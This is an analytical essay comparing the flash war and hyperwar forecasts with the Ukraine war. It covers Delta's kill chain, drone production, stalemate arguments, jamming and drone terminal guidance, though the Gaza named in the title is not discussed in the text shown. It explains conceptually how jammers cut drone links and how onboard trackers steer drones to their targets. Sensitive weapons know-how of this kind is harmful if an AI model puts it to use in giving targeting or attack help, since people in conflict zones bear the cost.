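# How the wars in Ukraine and Gaza changed ideas about machine-speed war

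## What flash war and hyperwar predicted

Flash war and hyperwar are ideas about what happens when computers make decisions in war faster than people can follow. A flash war is a rapid, unintended escalation in which automated systems on opposing sides react to each other and the fighting grows before anyone can step in. Paul Scharre set out the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Hyperwar is combat in which people have almost no part in the decisions between seeing an enemy and striking. The retired Marine Corps general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain defined it that way in *On Hyperwar*, which the U.S. Naval Institute published in July 2017. Scharre saw flash war as an accident that militaries should guard against, but Allen and Husain saw hyperwar as an advantage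 and wanted the United States to be ready to use it.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the war in Gaza from 2023 were the first large tests of both ideas. The results are hard to interpret without the original texts, because Scharre mostly described what could happen under certain conditions, and Allen and Husain wrote partly in fiction.

### The decision cycle

Hyperwar is based on the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, a model of combat devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. For example, an air-defence crew sees a trace on its radar (observe), works out whether it is a missile or an airliner (orient), chooses whether to fire (decide), fires (act), and looks at the radar again. When two opponents run these cycles against each other, the one who finishes sooner leaves the other responding to a situation that has already changed. Husain (2021), in *AI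 is Shaping the Future of War*, adds that each phase contains smaller loops and that a war consists of a great many loops running in parallel. A gun crew may complete a cycle in seconds while the headquarters above it takes days.

Software can take over different parts of this cycle. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action, so it decides as well as acts. One example is a drone that searches an area for radars and dives on whichever one it finds. A decision-support system gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but a person formally decides. A program that ranks suspected radar sites for an officer to approve is decision support, even if the officer approves every one.

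Scharre sorted human control over a machine into three modes, and most later writing uses his labels or similar ones. With a person "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for approval. With a person "on the loop", it continues unless someone stops it. With people "out of the loop", nobody can supervise the machine and correct it in time. Decision support keeps a person in the loop by definition, however little thought that person gives the decision. Scharre warned that operators who trust a system too readily are in the loop in name only.

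### Flash war

The term "flash war" comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes, in what traders called the flash crash. Gensler (2010), then chairman of the US futures regulator, described the sequence in *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*. A large trader set a computer program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in a market already short of buyers. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold a position for seconds, bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. Their trades raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume let the first program sell more. The market fell a further 6.4 per cent in 13 minutes. Then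 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back during the pause, and prices began to recover.

Regulators applied that kind of safeguard more widely. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), new "circuit breakers" required exchanges to suspend a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within the preceding five. Smaller crashes continued. Scharre counted more than 1,000 tripped circuit breakers on one day in August 2015, and the markets survived.

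Scharre extended the comparison to weapons, starting with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. Even a weapon with a low failure rate can still cause many accidents if it is used often enough. If it wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft in one encounter out of 10,000, and a campaign produces three million encounters, the expected number of such attacks is 300. Scharre's real example was the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

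According to Scharre, the harm a failure does depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the machine runs before someone corrects it. The Patriot crews noticed that something was wrong and stopped firing. A weapon with no human in the loop could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software would have the same flaw.

An enemy makes all of this worse. Armies hide their programs from each other, as trading firms do from competitors, so nobody can test beforehand how two opposing systems will interact. The two sides also can't easily clear up a misunderstanding once it starts. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles. Moscow had a hotline to Washington, but Scharre pointed out that a call would have settled nothing, since the Americans would have denied a real attack too. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged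 that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. An outside authority can halt all trading on a stock market, but war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'", so Scharre concluded that militaries would have to build their own circuit breakers. He preferred to have a person approve each engagement, so that a system that made one mistake could not go on to another without a new approval.

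The comparison between the flash crash and a flash war has weak points. Scharre conceded that analysts still disagreed about what caused the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation in connection with it, and Scharre claimed only that automated trading had at least made the fall worse. The comparison is also weak because a trading program can place another order at once and at almost no cost, whereas weapons have to travel and ammunition runs out. This limits how far an exchange between machines can go, although missiles and cyberattacks are closer to market conditions than tanks are.

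### Hyperwar

Allen and Husain noted that "hyperwar" had referred in the Second World War to a global conflict with many theatres at once. They redefined it as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. People would set broad aims, and machines would plan, carry out and adjust the operation through thousands of smaller decisions. They expected each cycle of the loop to take almost no time. They put nearly as much weight on what they called concurrency, the ability to coordinate many sensors and weapons at the same instant, which would let a small force gather at one point, strike and scatter before a larger enemy could reinforce.

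Two fictional scenes frame the argument. In one, dated January 2018, a swarm of autonomous weapons cripples an American destroyer whose crew cannot react in time. In the other, dated May 2027, software on a newer destroyer detects a cyberattack within microseconds and calls the crew to battle stations, and autonomous interceptors meet the incoming swarm. The ship survives, and its captain later reflects that almost every step that needed a human decision had put it at risk. Yet the captain personally releases the interceptors, with a sweep of the hand in virtual reality. A person still makes the choice to fight, so the word "almost" is an important part of the definition.

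In August 2018 they wrote about hyperwar again for the U.S. Naval Institute and broadened the idea beyond autonomous weapons. Its speed would come in almost equal parts from rapid AI analysis of intelligence and from AI support to commanders, and detecting, deciding and acting would all happen faster even where people controlled the weapons. A war in which officers approve every strike that software proposes doesn't meet the 2017 definition but may fit the 2018 description.

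Husain and Allen both had a commercial stake in the forecast. Husain had founded and ran the AI company SparkCognition, and Allen sat on its board. This helps explain why their article about a frightening kind of war ends by calling for investment in it, though it is no argument against what they wrote.

Chinese military writers also had a related idea, the battlefield singularity, the point at which combat becomes too fast for human commanders to follow. Kania (2017) introduced the term to English-speaking readers in *Battlefield Singularity*, based on a survey of Chinese-language sources. In these writings, commanders move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they keep final authority without taking part in each decision. Kania traced much of the enthusiasm to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. She attributed the idea only to "certain" thinkers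 in the People's Liberation Army, and noted that the army might be as reluctant to delegate to software as it was to junior officers. A later survey, CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, found that only a minority of Chinese writers expected machines to replace people completely, while many others held to the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars.

### Four claims

Discussions of machine-speed war tend to conflate four claims that can be true or false independently. The texts of the 2010s support some of these claims better than others.

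**Machines will fight faster than people can follow.** Allen and Husain wrote that the decision cycle at the tactical end of warfare would collapse to fractions of a second. The Chinese writers in Kania's survey expected something similar eventually. Scharre's version was much narrower. He thought the claim was already true of defence against salvos of missiles and rockets, for which at least 30 countries had bought systems that can fire without waiting for approval, and that faster enemy weapons might make it true of other tasks. He doubted it for much of the rest of combat, because approving a target takes little time when the weapon steers itself, and the delay hardly matters against soldiers on foot. Evidence for the claim would be combat decisions that people wanted to make but could not make in time.

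Scharre claimed that competition will lead rivals to remove people from decisions in order to keep up. Each side automates to act faster, which raises the pace for both and pushes them to automate further. Allen and Husain gave a motive for such a race by predicting that the more autonomous side would have the advantage. They also reported that rivals were investing and urged the United States to do the same, but they did not describe a spiral that either side might regret. Testing Scharre's claim takes care, because armies can have other reasons to automate. Scharre noted, for example, that if an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, its owner must choose between a drone that acts alone and one that takes only the offensive actions it was ordered to take earlier. Automation adopted to solve this communication problem is not evidence of a race for speed.

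One prediction was that interactions between machines would escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them. Scharre said that unexpected interactions between autonomous systems, or hacking, could produce a "flash war" in which "conflicts quickly spiral out of human control". He repeated the warning in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and, years later, in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* also warned of this, using trading algorithms as a cautionary example, and called an uncontrolled slide from crisis to war entirely possible. In *The Machine Beneath* (2018), Price, Walker and Wiley imagined a flash war that began with software recommendations and involved no fully autonomous weapons.

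*On Hyperwar* does not make this claim, since the attack on the destroyer it describes is deliberate from the start. In their 2018 article, Allen and Husain asked whether autonomous forces would bring more conflict and "escalatory reprisals", but they had a political cause in mind. Leaders may find force easier to justify when they risk machines instead of soldiers. A war is a fair test of Scharre's warning only if both sides have automated systems that are close enough to react to each other and are authorized to act in ways that widen the fighting. Because he was writing about a rare event, a war without one is little evidence against his warning unless those conditions came up often.

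The prediction that the faster side would win quickly came from writers on hyperwar. In 2017 they wrote that the side with more autonomous and simultaneous decisions would have a "decisive edge", and that superior speed of command would let American forces "consistently dominate". Husain went further in 2021, arguing that an enemy with a much slower OODA loop could not contend or respond. In *AI Will Change War*, a 2021 talk to a Pentagon programme, Allen and Husain spoke of an opponent's "moral collapse". AFCEA's *Hyperwar Is Coming Faster Than You Think* (2018), a trade report on a panel that included Husain, suggested that military superiority might go to the swiftest and that the balance could tilt in little more than a decade.

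The 2017 article claims less than its tone suggests. The fight that is "over in minutes" is a single attack on a single ship, and the article doesn't estimate how long a whole war would last. Both sides in that scene have autonomous swarms, and the attack fails, though the ship is damaged. The article's case for dominance assumes a slower enemy, and it says little about a war in which both sides speed up together. Scharre did not claim that speed would bring dominance. He accepted that faster reactions are an advantage on the battlefield, but he used "flash war" to describe how quickly people could lose control, whether or not anyone wins.

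### Five kinds of speed

"Faster" can mean at least five different things in war, and speeding up one does not necessarily speed up the next. Two of them concern the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

| Kind of speed | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement speed | How fast a weapon reacts once it faces a target or threat, often in seconds or less | A defensive gun fires at a mortar round in flight |
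| Kill-chain speed | The time from detecting a target to striking it | An observer reports a truck, and a shell lands ten minutes later |
| Target-production rate | How many targets an organisation can nominate and approve in a day | A headquarters that used to approve ten targets a day approves a hundred |
| Adaptation speed | How quickly each side changes its equipment, software and tactics in response to the other | Drone makers change radio frequencies two weeks after the enemy brings in a new jammer |
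| Campaign pace | How quickly a war moves towards a result, measured in ground taken, losses or months | An army reaches the enemy's capital in three weeks, or holds the same trenches for a year |

Before 2022, engagement speed was the only kind of speed in which machines had clearly overtaken people. Price and colleagues report that C-RAM, a system that protects American bases from rockets and mortars, can confirm an incoming round in fractions of a second and has a mode in which it fires without further permission. Two years earlier, Scharre had presented the same system as a model of human control, because an operator checked each target before the system fired. A weapon can thus react at machine speed and still wait for a person's approval, provided the person has only one thing to check.

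Scharre's warning is mostly about engagement speed, since the accidents he describes begin when weapons act on each other faster than a supervisor can intervene. Allen and Husain's forecast covers nearly every kind of speed in the table. They expected commanders to find and engage enemy formations far sooner, which is kill-chain speed, and to process far more information about possible targets. On adaptation, they predicted that one machine could copy its skills to every other machine at once. They also expected these gains to add up, so that a small force that repeatedly won at one decisive point would neutralise a much larger one.

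The boldest prediction of hyperwar is that fast engagements will add up to a fast campaign. This is true only if the enemy stays slow and the decisions that machines can speed up are the ones that slow the war down. An army that is waiting for shells, or for enough infantry to hold the ground it has taken, gains little from a quicker OODA loop.

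## Why fast drone strikes produced a slow war in Ukraine

Ukrainian troops can often hit a Russian vehicle or soldier within minutes of spotting it, yet the front barely moves. The campaign slowed after the first months of the war, partly because strikes became faster.

### From a drone's camera to a strike

Ukraine organises many of its strikes with Delta, software that gathers reports about the enemy and shows them on a shared digital map. Volunteers fighting Russian-backed separatists began the work in 2014, according to Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front. The volunteers' reconnaissance drones found targets for the artillery, but each sighting reached the gunners through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. For years the army largely preferred paper maps and radios. Delta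 spread after the 2022 invasion and became the army's unified system by the summer of 2025. It has company: CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* ranks Kropyva, a program that first caught on with artillery units, alongside Delta among the three most used. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's name for the network it wants to build for its own forces.)

One strike the reporters describe began with live drone video on the screens of an underground bunker. Coloured frames marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue and uncertain cases in orange. Then a frame flashed red to show a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a diamond-shaped marker appeared on the map of every unit nearby. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of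 the attack to drone teams in two other units, which could then try.

Several programs contribute to this sequence. CEPA's *The Heart of War* explains that Vezha collects many live drone feeds in one place, where viewers can put markers directly on the Delta map. A recognition program called Avengers searches the same video for military equipment. Ukrainian officials said in September 2024 that it was finding up to 12,000 Russian items a week. In 2025 the defence ministry said Avengers detected about 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in a video stream and took 2.2 seconds to detect a single object. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* repeats these figures. The ministry was describing its own product, and the 70 per cent figure does not measure how often Avengers marks something that is not a target.

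Most of the time saved probably came from reducing handovers between units and headquarters, rather than from the Avengers software's ability to recognise a target in two seconds. A person looking at the right video might need only a few seconds more to notice a tank. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, an article by an American who worked with the mission that assists Ukraine, compares Delta with the usual procedure in the US Army. In the US procedure, a sensor reports upwards, an intelligence section checks the report, a headquarters ranks it against other targets, another cell picks a weapon, and the order travels back down. Each handover takes time, and a vehicle can drive under cover while the report is still on its way. With Delta, the drone that finds a target can belong to a neighbouring unit, the analyst can sit somewhere else, and the unit that holds the ground can fire,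 all using the same entry on the same map. Avengers is more useful for handling the volume of video, because Ukrainian drones produce over 50,000 streams a month, far more than people can watch closely.

Delta also keeps a record of each target. An officer who clicked on a Russian howitzer could see when someone first spotted it, which Ukrainian units had attacked it and how often. The next crew can then avoid wasting a drone on a wreck or repeating a method that failed. In another case, Delta combined scattered sightings that meant little on their own and revealed a hidden Russian gun crew.

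### How much faster the kill chain became

Published figures for the time saved range from minutes to days because they do not all measure the same interval. The most useful one comes from a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps, who told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit reporting an enemy position and the first artillery rounds being fired. In 2026 it took three to five minutes, which is about four to seven times faster. This estimate is based on one officer's experience and excludes the time before the report and the shells' flight time.

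*Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* (Epstein, 2025) reports a much larger improvement, with Ukrainian forces frequently completing the whole process within two minutes. Deputy defence minister Yurii Myronenko told Business Insider that before Delta, it could take up to 72 hours to detect a target and pass on the data for a strike. This comparison is between something close to the worst old case and a good new one. The fastest units are drone units that use AI to help identify targets under human supervision. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* reports that they sometimes need just over 30 seconds from detection to destruction.

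Flight time limits how quickly a drone can strike. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers a little over three kilometres in two minutes and less than one kilometre in 30 seconds. The shortest strike times are therefore possible only when an armed drone is already close to the target, and software can do little to shorten the flight.

The first shot may also fail. One Ukrainian officer told researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, that it had taken "hours" to stop a tank with a small attack drone. The Economist's *Engines of war* reports the remark along with the officer's contrasting example, in which a drone spotted three tanks and five guided shells knocked them out in two minutes. The time to the first attack therefore understates how long a weapon that often misses takes to disable its target.

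Despite these reservations, several independent accounts agree that strikes that used to take tens of minutes now take only a few. That is much faster, but still far slower than the fractions of a second Allen and Husain had in mind. Three to five minutes gives an officer time to look at the picture and decide.

### A front covered by drones

Fast software is useful only if an army has drones to send. According to *A Thousand Snipers in the Sky*, another New York Times report, Ukrainian officials said the country had made more than a million first-person-view drones in 2024. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, usually into the target. Ukraine fired more drones that year than large-calibre shells of the most common type. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) gives a reported total of four million drones made and deployed in 2025,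 the vast majority of them small first-person-view types. That is an average of about 330,000 a month, compared with more than 80,000 a month in 2024. Russia claimed that it could make 4,000 first-person-view drones a day, or about 120,000 a month.

Drones came to cause most of the casualties over the same period. Roman Kusiv, the medical commander for Ukraine's eastern and southern fronts, told The Economist that their share of injuries had risen from 25 per cent at the end of 2023 to more than 50 per cent. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu, who regards the conflict as a hyperwar, cites estimates that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries on both sides in 2025. He also attributes to drones about 40 per cent of vehicles damaged in combat in 2024 and a reported 60 to 70 per cent by early 2025. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, credits drone units with more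 than 80 per cent of enemy casualties, although they make up only a fifth of the force. Kusiv's figure covers Ukrainian wounded and Zagorodnyuk's covers Russian losses, so they cannot form a single series, but both attribute more than half to drones.

A wide strip of ground now separates the two armies, and almost anything that moves there may draw a drone. In Kasapoğlu's account, the strip reaches about six miles (ten kilometres) to either side of the line of contact, and Ukraine can inflict steady losses across a belt of about 20 miles. Ukraine set out to create such a zone. In October 2025, War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, described a programme called Drone Line that was meant to create a strip 15 kilometres deep, with hopes of extending it to 40. Méheut and Konovalova credit Delta and the drones with helping to bring Russian advances "to a near standstill" by August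 2026.

### Why faster strikes slow an army down

As an invented example, suppose that a Ukrainian drone crew needs 20 minutes for each strike, from spotting a target to being ready for the next one. The crew could make 36 strikes in a 12-hour shift, but only 12 targets appear in its sector that day. Three stay in view for an hour, six for ten minutes and three for one minute. If the targets appear one after another and every strike that arrives in time succeeds, a shorter cycle has the following effect.

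| Length of cycle | Most strikes possible in 12 hours | Targets hit, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 36 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 144 | 9 |
| 2 minutes | 360 | 9 |
| 30 seconds | 1,440 | 12 |

Cutting the cycle from 20 minutes to two multiplies the crew's capacity by ten but adds only six strikes. Those six matter because they hit targets that used to escape, such as a truck crossing a field or a squad running between two woods. The Russians could once accept ten minutes in the open as a reasonable risk, but that risk is now very high. The gain also comes in jumps, since cutting the cycle from five minutes to two adds no strikes on this day.

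The results will change the next day as the Russians adapt. If their commanders stop sending trucks across the field, the two-minute crew may find only six targets and hit three, the same number the slow crew hit before. The faster equipment has still helped the crew's side, because without the trucks the Russian infantry at the front is running short of ammunition. Much of a fast kill chain's effect comes from deterring enemy movement, which strike counts don't measure.

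A second invented example shows how this affects the pace of an advance. A vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour crosses ten kilometres of drone-covered ground in 15 minutes. If the defenders spot it at the edge and need 20 minutes to respond, it gets across before they fire, but if they need only four, it has gone less than three kilometres. Attackers on foot are harder to see and can hide along the way, but at three kilometres an hour the crossing takes them more than three hours, and they arrive tired, in small numbers, with only what they can carry.

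Both armies have changed how they move troops and supplies. Kasapoğlu writes that Russia commonly sends groups of two to five men to slip between Ukrainian positions, then follows with motorcycles, buggies and more infantry if a gap opens. Soldiers on both sides walk for miles through ground that is too dangerous for armoured carriers. According to CSIS, the Russians have gone back to using donkeys and horses to move some of their supplies, and the Ukrainians to using hand carts. Ukraine also uses thousands of remote-controlled ground vehicles to carry ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy has announced that the army will receive 50,000 of them in 2026.

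Small groups can take a trench or a ruined house, but a breakthrough needs many troops in one place, and then fuel, shells and reinforcements to keep them going. Zagorodnyuk argues that drones find and attack large formations before they can finish assembling. Once an attack begins, supply trucks have to keep crossing the same ground, and defenders often find them easier to hit than the soldiers at the front. Defenders also have to move, to eat and to change shifts, but they can do most of their fighting from under cover, while attackers have to leave cover to advance. A two-minute strike therefore hurts attackers more than defenders, and when both armies can deliver one, neither advances far.

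An exercise in Estonia in May 2025, called Hedgehog, suggested what can happen to troops who have not learned to hide. Méheut and Konovalova report that Ukrainian drone units using Delta decimated NATO formations in simulated strikes. A Ukrainian officer who took part recalled that vehicles kept appearing on the Delta map, each a click away from destruction, and said that AI had helped to find them so quickly. The most widely circulated figures, that ten Ukrainian pilots put two NATO battalions out of action within hours, appear in Xpert.Digital's *The invisible revolution*, an enthusiastic piece about Delta on a marketing site, and deserve some caution.

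The Hedgehog exercise supports the first half of the mechanism, that troops who move in the open in front of a fast kill chain lose heavily. It doesn't show how many real drones would have missed or been stopped by jamming. It was also too short for the losing side to scatter and dig in, as the Russians and Ukrainians did. The result is better evidence about unprepared troops in their first hours of such a war than about the balance between two armies that have fought for four years.

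### Other explanations for the stalemate

The war had other reasons to slow down besides drones. In *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Stephen Biddle made the best-known argument that the war followed older patterns of fighting. He pointed out that armies with much the same weapons had produced both breakthroughs and deadlocks within a single year. In September 2022, Ukrainian forces broke a thinly held Russian line near Kharkiv and retook a large area in days. In the summer of 2023, they attacked deep, well-prepared defences in the south and gained little. The main difference was how well the defenders had dug in, how many lines they had and whether reserves stood behind them. Biddle argues that armies since the First World War have survived ever deadlier weapons by dispersing, using cover and coordinating infantry, armour and artillery, and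 that those that do this badly suffer in any decade.

The timing supports Biddle on one point, which is that drones cannot be the original cause of the stalemate, because minefields, trenches and artillery had stopped the front before drones dominated it. At the end of 2023, when the southern offensive had already failed, drones caused only a quarter of the injuries that Kusiv's medics treated. Ukraine's attack on Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 also gave the argument some support. Ukraine made a million first-person-view drones that year and Russia had plenty of its own, but Ukrainian troops still advanced quickly across a border where the defenders were few and surprised.

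But Biddle's essay came out before drone numbers multiplied. Edward Luttwak, a historian of strategy, also wrote in 2023 that drones would not decide the war, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025) replied that they had nonetheless changed its rules. Biddle and Zagorodnyuk would both expect exposed troops to die, but they disagree about how much skill can still achieve. Biddle thinks an army that disperses and combines its weapons well enough can still break a defence that has weak spots. Zagorodnyuk thinks established ways of attacking have stopped working, because an army that disperses enough to survive can no longer gather enough force to break through. A large, well-prepared offensive against a front that drones fully cover would be the best test, and neither side has carried out a successful one.

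A high share of casualties for drones is poor evidence that drones alone hold the front. The Economist reports that RUSI's researchers accept that drones cause more casualties than artillery, but attribute this partly to Ukraine's shortage of guns and of explosive charges for its shells. If drones caused 40 casualties a month and artillery 60, a shortage that cut artillery's total to ten would raise the drones' share from 40 per cent to 80, even though drones caused no more casualties than before. The two weapons also work together. A drone may stop a vehicle, for example, and shells then kill the infantry who climb out.

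Ukraine's leaders saw drones as a possible answer to a shortage of soldiers and to Russia's superior artillery, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre. The shortage of infantry helps to explain why Ukraine has not driven the Russians back, but on its own it should also have made Ukrainian lines easier to break. Drones are one plausible reason that thinly held positions survive, and weaker Russian attacks are another. A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* says Russian pressure used to be constant but has become intermittent as combat units deteriorate. The speaker gives drones some credit for Ukraine's better results, but gives more to the way its forces now combine drones with infantry and artillery.

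Production may matter more than any of these. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for the combination of accuracy and large numbers that cheap drones and commercial electronics have made possible. Zagorodnyuk calls it "affordable precise mass". For decades accurate weapons were expensive, and rich armies bought a modest number of them in place of many inaccurate shells. A commander with 50 guided missiles saves them for headquarters and bridges, but one whose country makes 330,000 drones a month can send three after one man and then ask two more units to try, as happened in the strike on the running soldier.

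The number of drones, and not only the speed of their strikes, could explain why the war became slow. A large stock of drones would make it dangerous to stay anywhere for long even with a 20-minute delay, whereas a two-minute kill chain hardly threatens an enemy who knows the defender has run out of drones. Experts whom Méheut and Konovalova consulted say that victory now depends less on the number of drones than on how fast they can be sent. They could be right about the next improvement even if speed doesn't explain the whole change in the war. When drones are already plentiful, better software adds more than another thousand drones would, but it would have achieved much less in 2022, when there were far fewer. No published figures separate the effect of speed from the effect of numbers.

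The evidence suggests that fortifications and artillery first stopped the front from moving, and that large numbers of cheap drones then made it much harder to advance again. Faster kill chains added to this difficulty by removing the short periods when troops could still cross open ground, but they were probably not enough to stop an army by themselves.

### A faster side without a quick victory

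The war moved fastest in the first weeks of the invasion, when Ukraine's kill chain was still slow. Russian columns drove to the edge of Kyiv while most of the Ukrainian army worked with radios and paper. Delta then helped reverse the advance. Yaroslav Honchar, one of its creators, used it inside the nearly encircled city to combine intelligence with tips from civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses, and within days Ukrainian troops were hitting the weak points this revealed. Honchar has an interest in crediting Delta, and the Russians had other troubles, including long supply lines. Still, this episode comes closest to what Allen and Husain predicted for a small force against a larger one. It depended on Russian forces being strung out along roads, and they eventually stopped moving that way.

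People close to the technology still expect speed to bring victory. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the New York Times that whichever side decides faster will have the advantage. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that a faster kill chain makes a side more likely to win. Bondar also thinks Ukraine is ahead of Russia, which is building its own equivalent of Delta. If so, Ukraine has had an advantage for some time and has used it mainly to stop Russia from advancing. That is a considerable success for a country fighting a larger invader, but it is far from dominance.

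The war in Ukraine does not fully refute the forecast, because it has not tested hyperwar in the 2017 sense. Ukrainian officers still choose most targets, and pilots still fly most of the drones. Zagorodnyuk calls fully autonomous weapons immature and says they often disappoint in combat. A side whose machines decided everything in milliseconds, against an enemy who needed 20 minutes, might do better than Ukraine has. But there is reason to doubt it, because the danger of moving is what slowed this war. Faster strikes would increase that danger, and someone still has to cross the ground to take it. Ukrainian units reportedly captured one Russian position in April 2026 using only aerial and ground robots. If robots could regularly take positions and hold them, this argument would weaken, because an army can accept losing machines in the open.

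Measured by losses, the campaign is fast. Forces News, a British military outlet, reports that Ukraine wants to almost double the number of Russians its drones kill or severely wound, to 60,000 a month. This target implies a strategy of attrition, in which Ukraine would win by removing soldiers from the fight faster than Russia could replace them. Faster strikes could bring that victory sooner, but it would still come through exhaustion after years of fighting rather than a sudden collapse.

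Ukraine's clearest strategic success with drones came at sea and owed little to speed. By March 2022 Ukraine had almost no navy left and faced a blockade of its grain ports. From October 2022 it attacked Russian warships with small explosive boats that operators steered over satellite links. At 15 knots, one of these boats takes almost 12 hours to get from Odesa to Sevastopol. According to Kasapoğlu, Ukraine has since destroyed or damaged about 30 per cent of the naval forces built around Russia's Black Sea Fleet and has ended the fleet's freedom of movement.

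## How jamming pushed Ukrainian and Russian drones towards autonomy

Ukrainian and Russian drone makers began automating attacks because jammers were cutting the radio link between pilot and drone, often seconds before impact. In the 2010s, writers on machine-speed war had instead expected armies to remove people from combat decisions because people react too slowly. Scharre mentioned jammed links in 2016, but only as a side issue in an argument that was mostly about speed.

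If an army's pilots are too slow, it needs something faster to replace them, but if jamming cuts them off from their drones, it can also look for a better connection.

### How a pilot loses a drone

A first-person-view drone depends on two radio links. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other carries the camera's video back. The pilot steers by that video, so both links must work until impact.

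A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone's radio link uses. The drone's receiver picks up the noise along with the pilot's commands, and if the noise is much stronger, the commands are lost. The jammer has an advantage at the end of an attack because the drone is usually much closer to it than to the pilot. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance makes the signal four times weaker. For example, a pilot might be ten kilometres from a truck that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is 200 metres from the truck, it is about 50 times closer to the jammer than to the pilot, and it receives the jammer's signal about 2,500 times more strongly.

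A jammer with a clear path to the pilot's video receiver can also drown out the picture from the drone's weak transmitter. Even without jamming, the picture often breaks up when the drone descends to attack, because trees or hills block the signal.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 300 metres to its target in about 11 seconds. If it loses contact with its pilot at the start of that stretch, it may carry on in a straight line and still hit a parked tank, but a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour will have moved 120 metres. The pilot had found the truck and reacted in time, so faster reactions would not have prevented the miss.

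### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has usually chosen. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells drones with this software. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the company's Lupynis-10-TFL-1 drone in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot selected an old car moving along a dirt road. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer can take control for the last 500 metres.

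In a typical system of this kind, the pilot selects a target and the software puts a frame around that part of the picture. It then looks for the same pattern in the next image, measures how far the pattern has moved from the centre, and turns the drone to bring it back. It repeats this many times a second. None of these steps needs a radio, so a jammer beside the target no longer has any effect.

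Software can follow a shape without identifying it, but The Fourth Law also trained a neural network on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Azhnyuk described the tools as simple compared with the AI in a data centre or a self-driving car. Such trackers can fail when smoke or a tree hides the target, or when a similar vehicle drives across the picture.

With terminal guidance, the pilot still decides what to attack but can lose the chance to reconsider. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link fails during that time and a civilian walks up to the target vehicle, the pilot can't call off the attack. Gunners accept the same limit whenever they fire a shell, so in this respect terminal guidance makes a drone more like older weapons. The drone doesn't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because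 a person chose its target.

### Hit rates, costs and numbers

In the best-known comparison of hit rates, the CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Crews that had needed eight or nine drones per target could then manage with one or two. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, so some of the improvement may reflect better crews receiving the new equipment first. A hit also doesn't always destroy a vehicle.

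Suppose a plain drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, so that each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. A $200 guidance module that raises the rate to 75 per cent cuts that to about $930. At these invented prices, even a much smaller improvement would pay for the module. At the 75 per cent rate, the guided drone could cost up to $2,500 before its hits became more expensive than the plain drone's. Both armies therefore have a financial reason to buy guidance, separate from any wish to make decisions faster.

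Manufacturers and armies make larger claims that are harder to check. Azhnyuk told NPR that much better capabilities can make a side "10,000 times more effective", far beyond the four- to eightfold gain that Bondar's ranges imply. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, cites a Russian claim that Russia's Lancet attack drone hit its target 77.7 per cent of the time by mid-2024. The Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000 and uses smuggled Nvidia computers for autonomous targeting. The claimed hit rate is similar to Bondar's upper range, but there is no matching rate for Lancets flown without autonomous targeting, so we cannot tell how much the software contributed.

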